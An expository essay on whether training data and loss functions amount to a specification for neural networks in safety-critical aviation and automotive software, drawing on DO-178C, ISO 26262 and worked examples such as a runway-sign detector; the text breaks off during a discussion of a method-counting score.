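# Whether a training objective and dataset amount to a specification of a learned system

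## What is a specification, and what does training supply?

A specification states what a system must do or be, in terms that inspectors can use to find faults in the finished system. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment, such as flight controls or railway signals, write a specification for each component and judge the component against it. A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through a collection of examples. The people training the network supply the examples (the dataset), a formula that scores the network's outputs (the loss function, or training objective) and a fixed layout of layers and connections (the architecture).

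Engineers disagree about whether these ingredients are the network's specification. Some say they are, because people wrote them down and the network was produced from them. Others say the network has no specification, because nobody wrote down what it should do with an input that the dataset lacks. In aviation the answer affects whether a product can fly, since regulators approve software by checking it against written requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that today's standards assume explicitly specified behaviour, while the intent behind a learned system "emerges implicitly from training". In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, however, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds runway signs in camera images and counted the training set among its requirements.

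People disagree partly because engineers use the word "specification" for several quite different documents. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how ordinary aviation software is developed and what happens in a training run.

### How aviation software gets from requirement to code

DO-178C is the usual standard for software aboard civil aircraft. The US standards body RTCA completed it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, under terms given in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C is still the current edition. EUROCAE's course page *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* (October 2026) presents it as the European standard, and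 RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) lists a revised FAA circular and a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software as work in progress.

How much work a software team must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Safety assessors who work separately from the programmers set an assurance level based on the worst thing the software could do to the aircraft if it misbehaved. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety, and it has no objectives. The level depends on how the software is used, so the same software can have different levels in different uses. Dmitriev and his co-authors considered three uses for their sign-reading network. Reading signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them is Level D. Braking the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign is Level C.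 Guiding an aircraft that taxis itself is Level B or A. The levels are also tied to numerical limits on failure. In an illustrative analysis, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) treats failing to detect a runway as a Level C failure that may happen at most once in 10,000 approaches, and a wrong pitch angle as a Level A failure with a limit of one in a billion.

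The software team refines the system requirements that fall to software into high-level requirements, which describe the software's intended behaviour at its boundary with the rest of the system. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, who served on the committee behind the standard, says developers then add architectural decisions and detail until they have low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write code directly.

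The runway-sign project illustrates refinement, though its figures are arbitrary. The whole system had to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away and answer within 500 milliseconds. The network inside that system receives only pixels, so the team converted the distance into a height in pixels. The network had to recognise any sign between 10 and 30 pixels tall in an image 128 pixels square. It had to do so within 100 milliseconds, which left the remaining time for the rest of the system, including the program that reads the lettering. Each conversion can introduce a mistake. If someone gets the camera geometry wrong, a network can meet the pixel requirement and still miss signs at 70 metres.

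Engineers therefore check every step, and they draw the process as a V. The requirements run down the left arm, from aircraft to system to high-level to low-level, with the code at the point. The tests run up the right arm, each opposite the requirements it checks. Testers compare individual units of code with the low-level requirements, the assembled software with the high-level requirements, and the installed system with the system requirements. Reviews of the requirements at each level catch errors like the one in the pixel example before anyone writes code based on them.

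Traceability connects the stages of the V through documented links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and back again. An auditor can follow the links down to see whether the team forgot a requirement, or up from a piece of code to see why it is there. Code with no requirement above it is suspect. Romanski told Electronic Design that one high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, that one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones, and that his company attaches a written explanation wherever the connection is not obvious. Sometimes developers have to add a "derived" requirement, which has no parent, perhaps because of the way a chosen processor handles memory. It goes back to the safety assessors in case it has introduced a new danger.

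The checks in the V are mostly verification, which tests whether each stage satisfies the one before it. Validation tests whether the requirements were right. Suppose a system is required to recognise signs at 75 metres and does so, but pilots turn out to need ten seconds' notice. At a taxiing speed of 15 metres per second, the system gives them only five, so it passes verification but fails validation.

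DO-178C leaves most of that second problem to others. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that the argument supports a conclusion about safety with evidence about correctness alone. That inference is sound only because a separate process supplies the system requirements and assesses the hazards. A team can follow the guidance throughout and still deliver a correct implementation of bad requirements.

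The same reconstruction shows what the higher levels add. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and that they comply with and trace to the system requirements. They must also show that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C adds the low-level requirements. Level B requires independence for certain checks, which in practice means that someone other than the author performs them. Moving from B to A leaves the main argument about the software unchanged and affects only how much confidence the evidence justifies.

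### What happens in a training run

Supervised learning is training on examples labelled with the right answers. The first issue of a draft aviation standard for machine learning was to cover only supervised learning, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

No public collection of airport sign images was available for training the runway-sign network, so its developers wrote a script that flew a simulated aircraft around four airports, in various weather and at various times of day, and saved images from the aircraft's camera. For each image, the script also recorded the desired answer, which was the location and type of each sign. The developers kept 500 images, shuffled them, and used 55% for training, 15% for comparing versions of the network, and 30% for testing.

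Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th training picture, $y_i$ for its desired answer and $n$ for the number of pictures. The network is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, the parameters. The loss $\ell$ compares an output with the desired answer and returns a penalty, larger for a worse output. Training is a search for parameters that make the average penalty small:

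$$\hat{\theta} \approx \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\theta$ that gives the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples. The sign is $\approx$ because practical searches on large networks seldom reach the exact minimum.

An optimiser is the procedure that carries out the search. The sign team used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a standard choice. It starts from some initial setting of the parameters, takes a small batch of training pictures, works out in which direction a slight change of each parameter would lower the average loss on that batch, and moves all the parameters a little that way:

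$$v \leftarrow \mu v - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + v$$

Here $L_B$ is the average loss on the batch, $\nabla_\theta$ gives its slope with respect to each parameter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The term $\mu v$ carries over part of the previous step, so that the steps vary less from batch to batch. A training set of 275 pictures gives 21 full batches of 13, so 30 passes take about 630 steps. The team then froze the parameters.

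Training also involves chance, since programs commonly draw the initial parameters at random and shuffle the examples between passes. The computer uses a formula to generate the random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so a team that records the seed can repeat the same choices later.

People make some of these choices directly, automated searches make others, and the optimiser produces the parameters:

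| Item | In the runway-sign network | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 275 simulated pictures with signs located and classified | People choose the airports and conditions; a script makes the pictures and labels |
| Loss | Weighted sum of errors in the position and size of a sign, in confidence and in type | People choose the terms; an automated search sets the weights |
| Architecture | YOLO v2, an existing object-detection design, with a 128 × 128 pixel input | People |
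| Optimiser and its settings | Gradient descent with momentum; batches of 13, learning rate 0.001, at most 30 passes | People choose the method; an automated search sets these three values |
| Random seed | Any whole number | People, or the software's default |
| Parameters | The numbers inside the network | The optimiser |

The boundary between choosing and producing is a little unclear, since the sign team let a program try combinations of settings and keep the best. But people decided which settings to vary and how to score the results, though not the value of any individual parameter. Durand and his co-authors contrast this with a conventional yaw controller, whose constants an engineer derives from physics or requirements.

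A low average loss on the training set is weak evidence by itself, because a network can do well on the pictures it was trained on and badly on new ones. Developers therefore also use a held-out test set, which plays no part in setting the parameters. (The set used to compare versions is called the "validation set", though it has nothing to do with validation in the systems engineer's sense.) Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team keep the test set hidden from the developers. The sign team was less strict. Its network scored worse on the test pictures than on the validation pictures, so the team studied the failures and found that some conditions had too few training examples and some labels were imprecise. It made corrections and trained again, repeating this until the network passed, with a final average precision above 99% against a requirement of 95%.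 This is reasonable for a demonstration, but the 99% would be stronger evidence if the team had not used the same test pictures to guide its corrections.

### Three documents under one name

When an engineer speaks of a system's specification, the document in question may be any of these:

- A **behavioural specification** lays down the acceptable outputs for each permitted input and leaves the inside of the system open.
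- A **construction procedure** is a complete set of instructions for producing the system.
- A **design description** is an account of the system's internal parts, what each is for and why it is there.

A safety argument can rely on a specification only if the specification covers untested inputs, exists independently of the product, and can be failed by a product. It must cover untested inputs because an aircraft in service, for example, will encounter many of them. A product must be able to fail it because a description that would fit any product is useless for inspection.

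Aviation practice includes versions of all these tests. According to the summary of DO-178C in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, each document in a certification file should define responses for the range of valid input data, and a person or a tool should be able to check it for correctness. Holloway and Graydon note that developers should make every document complete, but that no objective in DO-178C directly requires them to show that their high-level or low-level requirements are complete. The completeness of requirements is therefore partly assumed for ordinary software too.

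Romanski warned against tools that generate tests by analysing code, because those tests are not independent of the code. They risk confirming what the code does, when their purpose is to find out whether it does what it should. Where tests or requirements come from matters more than when they are written. An engineer may write requirements for an existing program, provided she derives them from the program's purpose and not from its behaviour.

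A sorting routine illustrates how much the documents differ. Suppose a programmer has to supply one that takes a list of up to 50 whole numbers, each between 0 and 65,535, and returns them in ascending order.

Its behavioural specification is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurred there. In symbols, for an input $a$ of length $n$ the output $b$ must be a rearrangement of $a$ with $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$. There are more than $10^{240}$ possible lists, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, but the specification determines what counts as correct for every one. It came from the need for sorted lists, and it would be the same if the programmer had never started work. Many routines would fail it. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it a routine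 that always returned a row of zeros would pass. That omission would be a defect in the specification, and only validation could catch it.

The construction procedure for the same routine consists of the source code, the exact version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), the compiler settings and the processor type. For assurance, the procedure must be complete, leaving nothing to the discretion of whoever runs the build. Developers following DO-178C control the build environment because a different compiler version may turn the same source into slightly different machine code. The equivalent record for a network is longer. To repeat a training run, Durand and his co-authors would keep the data and labels, the architecture and settings, the initial and final parameters, the seeds, the hardware, the software versions and the logs.

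A delivered copy of the sorting routine can fail to match its construction procedure, for instance if somebody built it with last year's compiler. But a copy can also match the procedure and still sort wrongly. Suppose the programmer's loop stops one place too early, so that the routine never moves the first number in the list. It sorts 1, 3, 2 correctly but returns 3, 1, 2 unchanged. A copy with this fault matches its construction procedure because the fault is in the source code and the compiler reproduced it. The procedure determines an output for every list, including lists nobody has tried, but it contains no separate standard by which 3, 1, 2 is a wrong answer, so a tester who took the expected results from the code would record 3, 1, 2 as correct.

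The design description explains how the routine works inside. The programmer might have chosen insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already handled. After every pass, the numbers handled so far are in order. This must hold for any list, and it lets a reviewer see why the routine sorts lists that nobody has tested. The description would also say why the programmer chose this method, which is fast enough for at most 50 numbers and needs almost no extra memory. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation describes conventional design in this way, as work "done by humans for humans" that others can follow and audit.

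Now suppose a colleague swaps in quicksort, a faster method for long lists, which splits the list and then calls itself on the pieces. Every output is still correct, so the new routine meets the behavioural specification. But the design description is now false, and any calculation that relied on it is no longer valid, such as a proof that the program cannot run out of memory in flight. How much this would matter to a certifier depends on the software's assurance level. The FAA counts the design description and source code as part of the data that define the approved product for Levels A to C, but not for Level D.

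## Why do some safety engineers treat training data as requirements?

Programmers can write ordinary flight software directly from its low-level requirements. A neural network has no equivalent document, because nobody writes out which combinations of pixels or sensor readings should lead to which answer. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that the training data serve as these requirements, so engineers should check a training set as they check requirements. Both worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and their position paper makes the argument more explicitly than most.

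### From requirements to examples

Banks and Ashmore separate requirements for the learning algorithm, or optimiser, from requirements for what the trained network should do. Engineers can specify, refine and test the optimiser like any other program, so the paper leaves its requirements aside. They think a team can write only general requirements for the network's behaviour. If a team could write down the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related system.

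The written requirements are general, but the trained network still gives a definite output for every input. According to Banks and Ashmore, the missing detail comes from the training data, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. They conclude that because the data determine the behaviour, engineers can regard the data as "an abstract form of the LLR" (low-level requirements). Any argument that the network behaves correctly must then include an argument that the data are right.

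The paper's argument for that conclusion is missing a step. A compiler also helps to determine what a program does, but nobody calls it a requirement. Low-level requirements differ from a compiler in that testers also check the code against them. A training set helps to build the network, but testers can check the network against it only on the inputs it contains. Each labelled example specifies the correct output for one input, and critics object that almost every input a network receives in service lies outside the set.

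Treating training data as low-level requirements is a weaker claim than saying that the data are the whole specification, because a reviewer can still find errors in the data by checking them against the written high-level requirements.

Banks and Ashmore judge machine learning against the "4+1" principles, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly distilled from software safety standards in 2013. Under the first four, engineers should identify the safety requirements of the whole system, preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down, show that the software satisfies them, and find and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the software introduces. The "+1" is that confidence in the software should match its contribution to the risk. Banks and Ashmore concede that current practice adequately meets only the first principle and the "+1", and even those only "arguably". Nobody can write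 down the exact behaviour, so the intent of the requirements may be lost as engineers break them down. Verification cannot fully assure the behaviour, and engineers cannot predict it well enough to find all the hazards. Monitors around the network might help, but they could cancel out the benefit of using a network. Treating the data as requirements is mainly an attempt to preserve intent, and the problems with verification and hazards remain.

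To say what checking the data would involve, they start from seven properties that DO-178C requires of low-level requirements and look for equivalents in a training set. They arrive at nine areas in which engineers need confidence, some of which serve more than one property:

| Property of low-level requirements | Equivalent for training data |
|---|---|
| Comply with the high-level requirements | There are enough data, and they cover both normal and abnormal conditions |
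| Accurate and consistent | Correct in form and meaning; free of contradictions |
| Compatible with the target computer | The same |
| Verifiable | The same |
| Conform to standards | The same |
| Traceable | Related to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Algorithmically correct | Related to that intent; free of bias; correct in form and meaning |

Banks and Ashmore infer from this mapping that the nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The mapping most directly supports a slightly different claim, that the nine areas cover everything on the old list. It doesn't address whether training data have problems with no counterpart in ordinary requirements. Banks and Ashmore do mention a few extra concerns, such as where the data came from, who controls changes to them and how much they were processed before training.

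### A drone that has to know when it has landed

Banks and Ashmore's worked example is a fictional system for a medium-sized drone. The system requirement is to detect a landing on an unprepared strip. Aircraft usually do this with a switch on the undercarriage that responds when the wheels take the weight, but Banks and Ashmore assume that rough ground rules this out. The designers instead give a neural network four readings: vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. The high-level software requirement is to classify the drone's status from these readings as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

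For ordinary software, engineers would next write formulas, such as one stating that the drone has landed if its height and airspeed are both below certain values. In the example, the team uses training data instead. It records a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various conditions, and a tool then generates a much larger set of examples from the recordings.

The recordings are unlikely to cover all the conditions in which the drone might land. If the weather stayed dry throughout the recording flights, an engineer who treats the data as requirements would see that a requirement for wet landings is missing. Banks and Ashmore suggest that the operator may then have to restrict the drone's use until the team has collected more data. The generating tool does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because it can amplify any bias in the original recordings.

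Recordings can also be accurate and varied but contain no sensor failures, since few people would land an aircraft with deliberately failed instruments to collect data. Conventional software requirements specify how to handle bad readings, so Banks and Ashmore want training examples of bad readings too. They describe a landing in which the altimeter reads 100 feet but every other reading indicates a landing. The label should still be "landing", and the team can make such examples artificially without endangering anyone. Someone must first decide how many simultaneous failures to include, as they would when writing an ordinary requirement. Banks and Ashmore think one failed input is a reasonable case but three at once is not.

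The hardest case is a contradiction. On a very smooth landing in the wet, reflections may make the altimeter read high while both accelerations stay low. The readings then look much like those of a drone in flight, but the label is "landing". Two ordinary requirements that demanded different outputs for the same input would hold up a review until somebody chose between them. Training has no such step. Imagine ten examples with practically identical readings, nine labelled "in the air" and one labelled "landing". If the network gives "landing" a probability $p$ and "in the air" the rest, the usual loss for classification, averaged over the ten, is

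$$-\tfrac{9}{10}\ln(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{10}\ln p,$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/10$. A well-trained network would therefore be 90% confident that a drone on the ground was still flying. Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of $p$ more precise. Banks and Ashmore suggest looking for such contradictions with statistical tests, and if necessary redesigning the system with another sensor that can tell the two situations apart.

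The strongest part of their case is that treating the ten examples as requirements would show an engineer that no network could satisfy all ten with those four inputs. An engineer who saw the examples as raw material might blame the wrong answer on poor training and try a bigger network.

### Data alongside written rules

Other engineers with similar views give the data a smaller share of the specification. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) define a network's specification as a combination of data, which specify input-output behaviour, and conventional rules such as traffic law. They treat both as behavioural specifications, but describe the knowledge in the data as "implicit". They propose that certification include validating the data as a new type of specification, for example by making sure that a self-driving car's training set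 contains no recordings of risky driving.

They tried this on networks that output a suggested motion for a car on a motorway, given 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. The safety rule was that a network must never output a large leftward velocity when a vehicle is on the left. They first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. They then translated each network into mathematical constraints and used a solver to search for the largest leftward velocity it could output with a vehicle on the left.

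The networks had all learnt from the same data, but the maximum velocity was about 0.5 metres per second for one and 2.1 for another. To the team's surprise, not all of them could guarantee the safety property. For the largest network, the solver ran out of time before finding a maximum, but it did prove in about three hours that the velocity could never exceed 3 metres per second. Checking the data was therefore not enough to make the networks safe, and the team found the difference between them only by checking them against a written rule. The networks also differed in size, so we can't tell from this experiment how much networks with a single architecture would have varied.

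Written rules work for lane changes because engineers can state them in terms of positions and speeds. They work less well for things that are easier to recognise than to define. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF, gives the example of a pedestrian detector. The dictionary it quotes defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" corrects that mistake, but then "person" needs a definition, and the dictionary offers "human". Each definition relies on another word, and none specifies what a computer should look for in an image.

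Pictures can help here because a team can include images of people in wheelchairs without defining anything. According to the white paper, data may supplement the written items of a specification, and may sometimes be the only way to specify the function. It adds that data can introduce unexpected behaviour. For both reasons, it says, engineers must treat the dataset as part of the system specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as any other part.

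One of these reasons supports the conclusion better than the other. There is good reason to count pictures as specification if they express something that words cannot. Causing unexpected behaviour would only be a reason to control them carefully, as engineers would control a compiler. The white paper defines a specification behaviourally, as a collection of requirements that together form the criteria for a system's functions and attributes. It then lists an unsolved challenge, which is to identify "additional behaviours introduced during training" so that engineers can assess their effect on safety and accept or reject them. To call a behaviour additional, engineers need some standard other than whatever the data produced. The white paper seems consistent with this, since it calls the data only a part of the specification and proposes adding to the written part as engineers discover such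 behaviours.

Data and rules may still leave out what the network is for. Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, compares two systems that pick out pictures containing stop signs, one that gathers pictures for training and one that runs in a self-driving car. Suppose the gathering system receives 1,000 pictures, of which 200 contain a stop sign, and returns 400, of which 190 do. It has found 95% of the stop-sign pictures, but more than half of what it returns is wrong. That is acceptable for gathering, because people need to check only 400 pictures to remove the mistakes. In a car, so many false alarms would cause needless stops and perhaps rear-end collisions. The two systems could share an algorithm and a training set and get identical scores, and the data would not show that only the gathering system was good enough.

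Berry's specification therefore consists of the measures, the acceptable values (often those that humans achieve), and the facts about the context that justify the values. For a learned system, it also includes the real-world data the system learned from. The measures and values specify the system's behaviour statistically. The training data seem to be included for a different reason, since Berry lists them as something the system needs to function correctly, and the same would be true of any ingredient in a construction procedure.

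Including the data has a price, which Berry explains with a formula from the software engineers Zave and Jackson:

$$D, S \vdash R$$

Here $D$ is a set of assumptions about the world, $S$ is the specification and $R$ is what the customer wants to happen in the world. The formula means that $R$ follows from $D$ and $S$ together. For ordinary software, a proof could in principle settle whether the code implements $S$. Once $S$ contains data about the real world, the question becomes partly empirical, and $D$ has to include the assumption that the data are true and representative. Berry accepts that deciding whether a system meets such a specification takes engineering judgement and will not give a simple yes or no.

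If training data are awkward as a standard because they were also used to build the product, a team could use different data instead. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who work for the car-parts maker DENSO, propose in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that the test data be treated as the requirements specification and the training data as an indirect part of the design specification. Customer and developer would agree on the test data at the start. In their sample specification, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The network has to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a fine night. This is a behavioural specification that a product can fail. Their proposed design specification is really a construction procedure, since it lets others repeat the training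 but does not explain the network's internal parts.

Kuwajima and colleagues point out that most teams instead collect one body of data and split it into training and test sets. Any gap in the training set is therefore probably in the test set too. Engineers also disagree about how much the distinction between the two sets should matter. Delseny and colleagues report that their group was sharply divided over whether only the test data need to be representative of real conditions.

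The view still has supporters. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write that machine learning typically replaces detailed software specifications with representative datasets. They describe data "as an encoding of component specifications", but they have engineers write safety requirements first. Their stop-sign detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. Engineers translate this and two related requirements into a minimum score that the network must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. They write requirements for the data and collect the data only after that. The data then serve as a behavioural specification below a written one, which is close to the position of Banks and Ashmore.

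For systems built on language models, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a growing practice of writing requirements as an "executable specification" made up of reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds. The datasets are used to evaluate a system, not to train it, so the practice is closer to the DENSO proposal.

### What reviewers can find

When a team treats training data as requirements, a wrong label or a shortage of snowy pictures becomes a defect in a controlled document, which reviewers can look for before anyone trains a network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers took this approach when they upgraded the runway-sign network from Level D to Level C. They wrote requirements for the datasets, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and various camera positions.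 They then tagged each image with the requirements it served and built a tool to trace the links.

The resulting table lists 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. A reviewer can see that snow is scarce and ask whether 48 images are enough. An outsider can also see that the images add up to 552 by time of day but only 480 by weather, so 72 of them seem to have no weather tag. However, the written requirement is only that the datasets must contain images taken in snow, so a reviewer checking the data against it would have to accept even a single snow image.

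The sign team puts the data one level higher than Banks and Ashmore do, treating the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level requirements. The reason given in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) is that a trained network consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into source code. So the data serve as a behavioural specification, and the network as instructions for writing the code. The disadvantage is that nobody can trace a particular parameter to a particular requirement. This did not matter at Level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements, but it did at Level C.

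The team addressed this by running two networks of different designs, with a monitor that suppresses the output when they disagree. Of the 23 objectives it analysed for Level C, the team met 14 directly, met 4 by testing the network model instead of the final code, and relied on the paired networks to justify the other 5. It trained the second network on images from a different flight simulator to make the two less likely to share mistakes. Using different datasets is slightly awkward for the idea that a dataset is a requirement, because both networks have the same job and should have the same requirements. It makes more sense to think of the datasets as two separate attempts to express one requirement, either of which could be wrong.

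Some of the white paper's contributors have since applied a similar method to images of runways seen from landing aircraft. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) translated constraints on the landing system into properties of images, then used these to derive data quality requirements that reviewers can verify. European guidance also calls for requirements of this kind. But *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that it is difficult to turn high-level requirements into data requirements with current techniques.

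Reviewing the examples themselves is even harder. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) is guidance from a British professional network for safety engineers. Its third edition (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) states that training data encode the requirements, but only implicitly, so neither developers nor customers can review those requirements directly. It recommends plotting the data, looking for outliers and rare cases, and then arguing separately that the data suit the intended behaviour.

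The same guidance illustrates the difficulty with a team building a recogniser for British traffic signs. The team might include signs from continental Europe and elsewhere in the training set because the variety could make the network more robust, even though the customer doesn't need a system that recognises foreign signs. A training set chosen well for teaching the network would then misrepresent what the customer wanted.

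## Why do others say a training set cannot replace a specification?

Engineers in the car industry were writing about this problem years before Banks and Ashmore. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, came out in November 2011 and covers the electronics and software in road vehicles. It follows the same V as DO-178C and also grades rigour by risk, but it letters the grades in the opposite order, with Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D the strictest and A the least strict.

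Engineers from the certification firm TÜV SÜD and the parts maker Bosch soon examined whether the standard suited driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, argue that each step down the V depends on knowledge about the world. To turn "the airbag must open in an accident" into a rule software can follow, engineers assume that an accident is an event in which acceleration exceeds a certain threshold. They make this assumption before writing any code, so they can examine it.

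Object recognition has no such assumption, because nobody can describe every object a car might meet. Engineers collect samples, choose a general-purpose function with adjustable parameters, and fit it to the samples. The link between "obstacle" and the sensor readings exists only after the fitting, when much of the software is already finished. Spanfelner and colleagues accept that the samples are a "partial specification". But even thousands of hours of labelled driving data would cover a very small part of possible situations, and nothing yet specifies the right classification for the rest.

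This weakens the tests on the right-hand side of the V. Module tests can show that programmers implemented the general-purpose function and the learning algorithm correctly. But a team could test every neuron of an untrained network and confirm that each computes what it was designed to compute, without learning whether the car brakes when it should.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo took up the argument with a different example, pedestrian recognition. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite psychological evidence that rules only partially capture human categories such as "pedestrian", so examples are needed too. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, nevertheless conclude that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification".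 They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

### Where the examples run out

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Suppose a classifier has to answer yes or no based on 20 yes-or-no readings. It has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. A set of 10,000 different labelled examples fixes less than 1% of the answers, and $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ different classifiers agree with every example. An engineer would immediately reject most of them as absurd, but she would need knowledge that isn't in the examples to do so.

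Training picks one of these classifiers, and the pick depends partly on the kind of function that engineers chose to fit. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to samples from a sine curve. If the samples all lie between 0 and 0.5, the line $y = x$ is never wrong by more than about 0.02. At $x = 3$ the line gives 3 and the sine curve gives 0.14. Nobody could discover the mistake from the samples. (How much real networks differ when they learn from the same data is a matter for experiment.)

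Salay and Czarnecki add that nothing guarantees that a training set is representative of the inputs a car will receive. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives the example of a dataset with no night scenes for a car that is meant to drive at night. This objection is weaker because it counts against careless datasets more than against datasets in general. Someone writing a requirement can forget about night too, and Banks and Ashmore want reviewers to look for this kind of omission. But reviewers can find it only if they know from some other document that the car will drive at night.

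Dangerous situations are often rare, so a representative training set contains few examples of them. Suppose a child runs into the road in one frame out of every 100,000. A representative set of a million frames has ten such frames, and a network that gets all ten wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. A written rule that the car must never hit a child applies to those ten frames as fully as to the rest. Salay and Czarnecki would give high-risk inputs more weight in the dataset to lower the error rate where errors do more harm. That seems sensible, but it requires a hazard analysis to decide which inputs are high-risk.

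Conditions also keep changing after the team has collected its data. A training set from before electric scooters became common has few people riding them, whereas a requirement to detect every person in the car's path already covers the riders. Written requirements can also go out of date, for instance if they assume a top speed that scooters later exceed, but they tend to last longer because the people writing them can leave out details that don't matter.

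### Correct by construction

Both Waterloo papers repeat Spanfelner and colleagues' description of a model fitted to examples as "correct by construction" with respect to those examples. Engineers often use the phrase as praise, because a program generated from a formal specification through steps that each preserve the specified behaviour matches the specification without further testing. A trained network matches its examples only because the optimiser searched for parameters that made it match. Close agreement shows that the search went well, but it is no evidence that the examples were right or that the network does well on other inputs. Salay and colleagues therefore conclude that training is not a form of verification.

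If an annotator has labelled some cyclists as road signs, a network that repeats the mistake agrees with its training set, and a tester who takes the expected answers from that set will pass it. Spanfelner and colleagues explain that, from the software designer's point of view, any implementation that handles the example data correctly "is basically correct". The error is in the samples or the choice of function, which ordinary software tests do not cover.

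A held-out test set helps, because the optimiser did not use its answers. But Spanfelner and colleagues point out that passing such a test shows compliance with the test samples, not with the safety goals in general. Engineers can draw conclusions about other inputs only by assuming that those inputs resemble the test samples, and the same worries about representativeness and drift apply to that assumption.

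The phrase is a slight exaggeration, since training usually leaves some errors. The Waterloo papers allow for this by adding "up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm". These errors are a problem for the view that training examples are requirements. Under ISO 26262, unit tests should demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that engineers must treat every failure on the test set as serious. If each training example were a low-level requirement, a network that got 1% of a million examples wrong would violate 10,000 requirements. Teams accept networks like that because they are working to a required overall score, which comes from outside the data. The runway-sign network, for example, had to reach 95% average precision.

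### Counting the methods that remain

Salay and Czarnecki also tried to measure how much a missing specification matters. ISO 26262 lists methods for checking software, such as inspecting the code or testing it against requirements. At each ASIL, the standard highly recommends a method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation. Salay and Czarnecki worked out which methods engineers could still use if they had no specification but could understand how the software worked, and which they could use if they had a specification but could not understand the software. If the methods are numbered $i = 1, 2, \dots, n$, the score at ASIL $a$ is

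$$S_a = \frac{c_1 w_{1a} + c_2 w_{2a} + \dots + c_n w_{na}}{w_{1a} + w_{2a} + \dots + w_{na}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if engineers can still use method $i$ and 0 if they can't. The weight $w_{ia}$ is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it recommends it. The score is the share of the standard's recommendations, by weight, that engineers can still follow.

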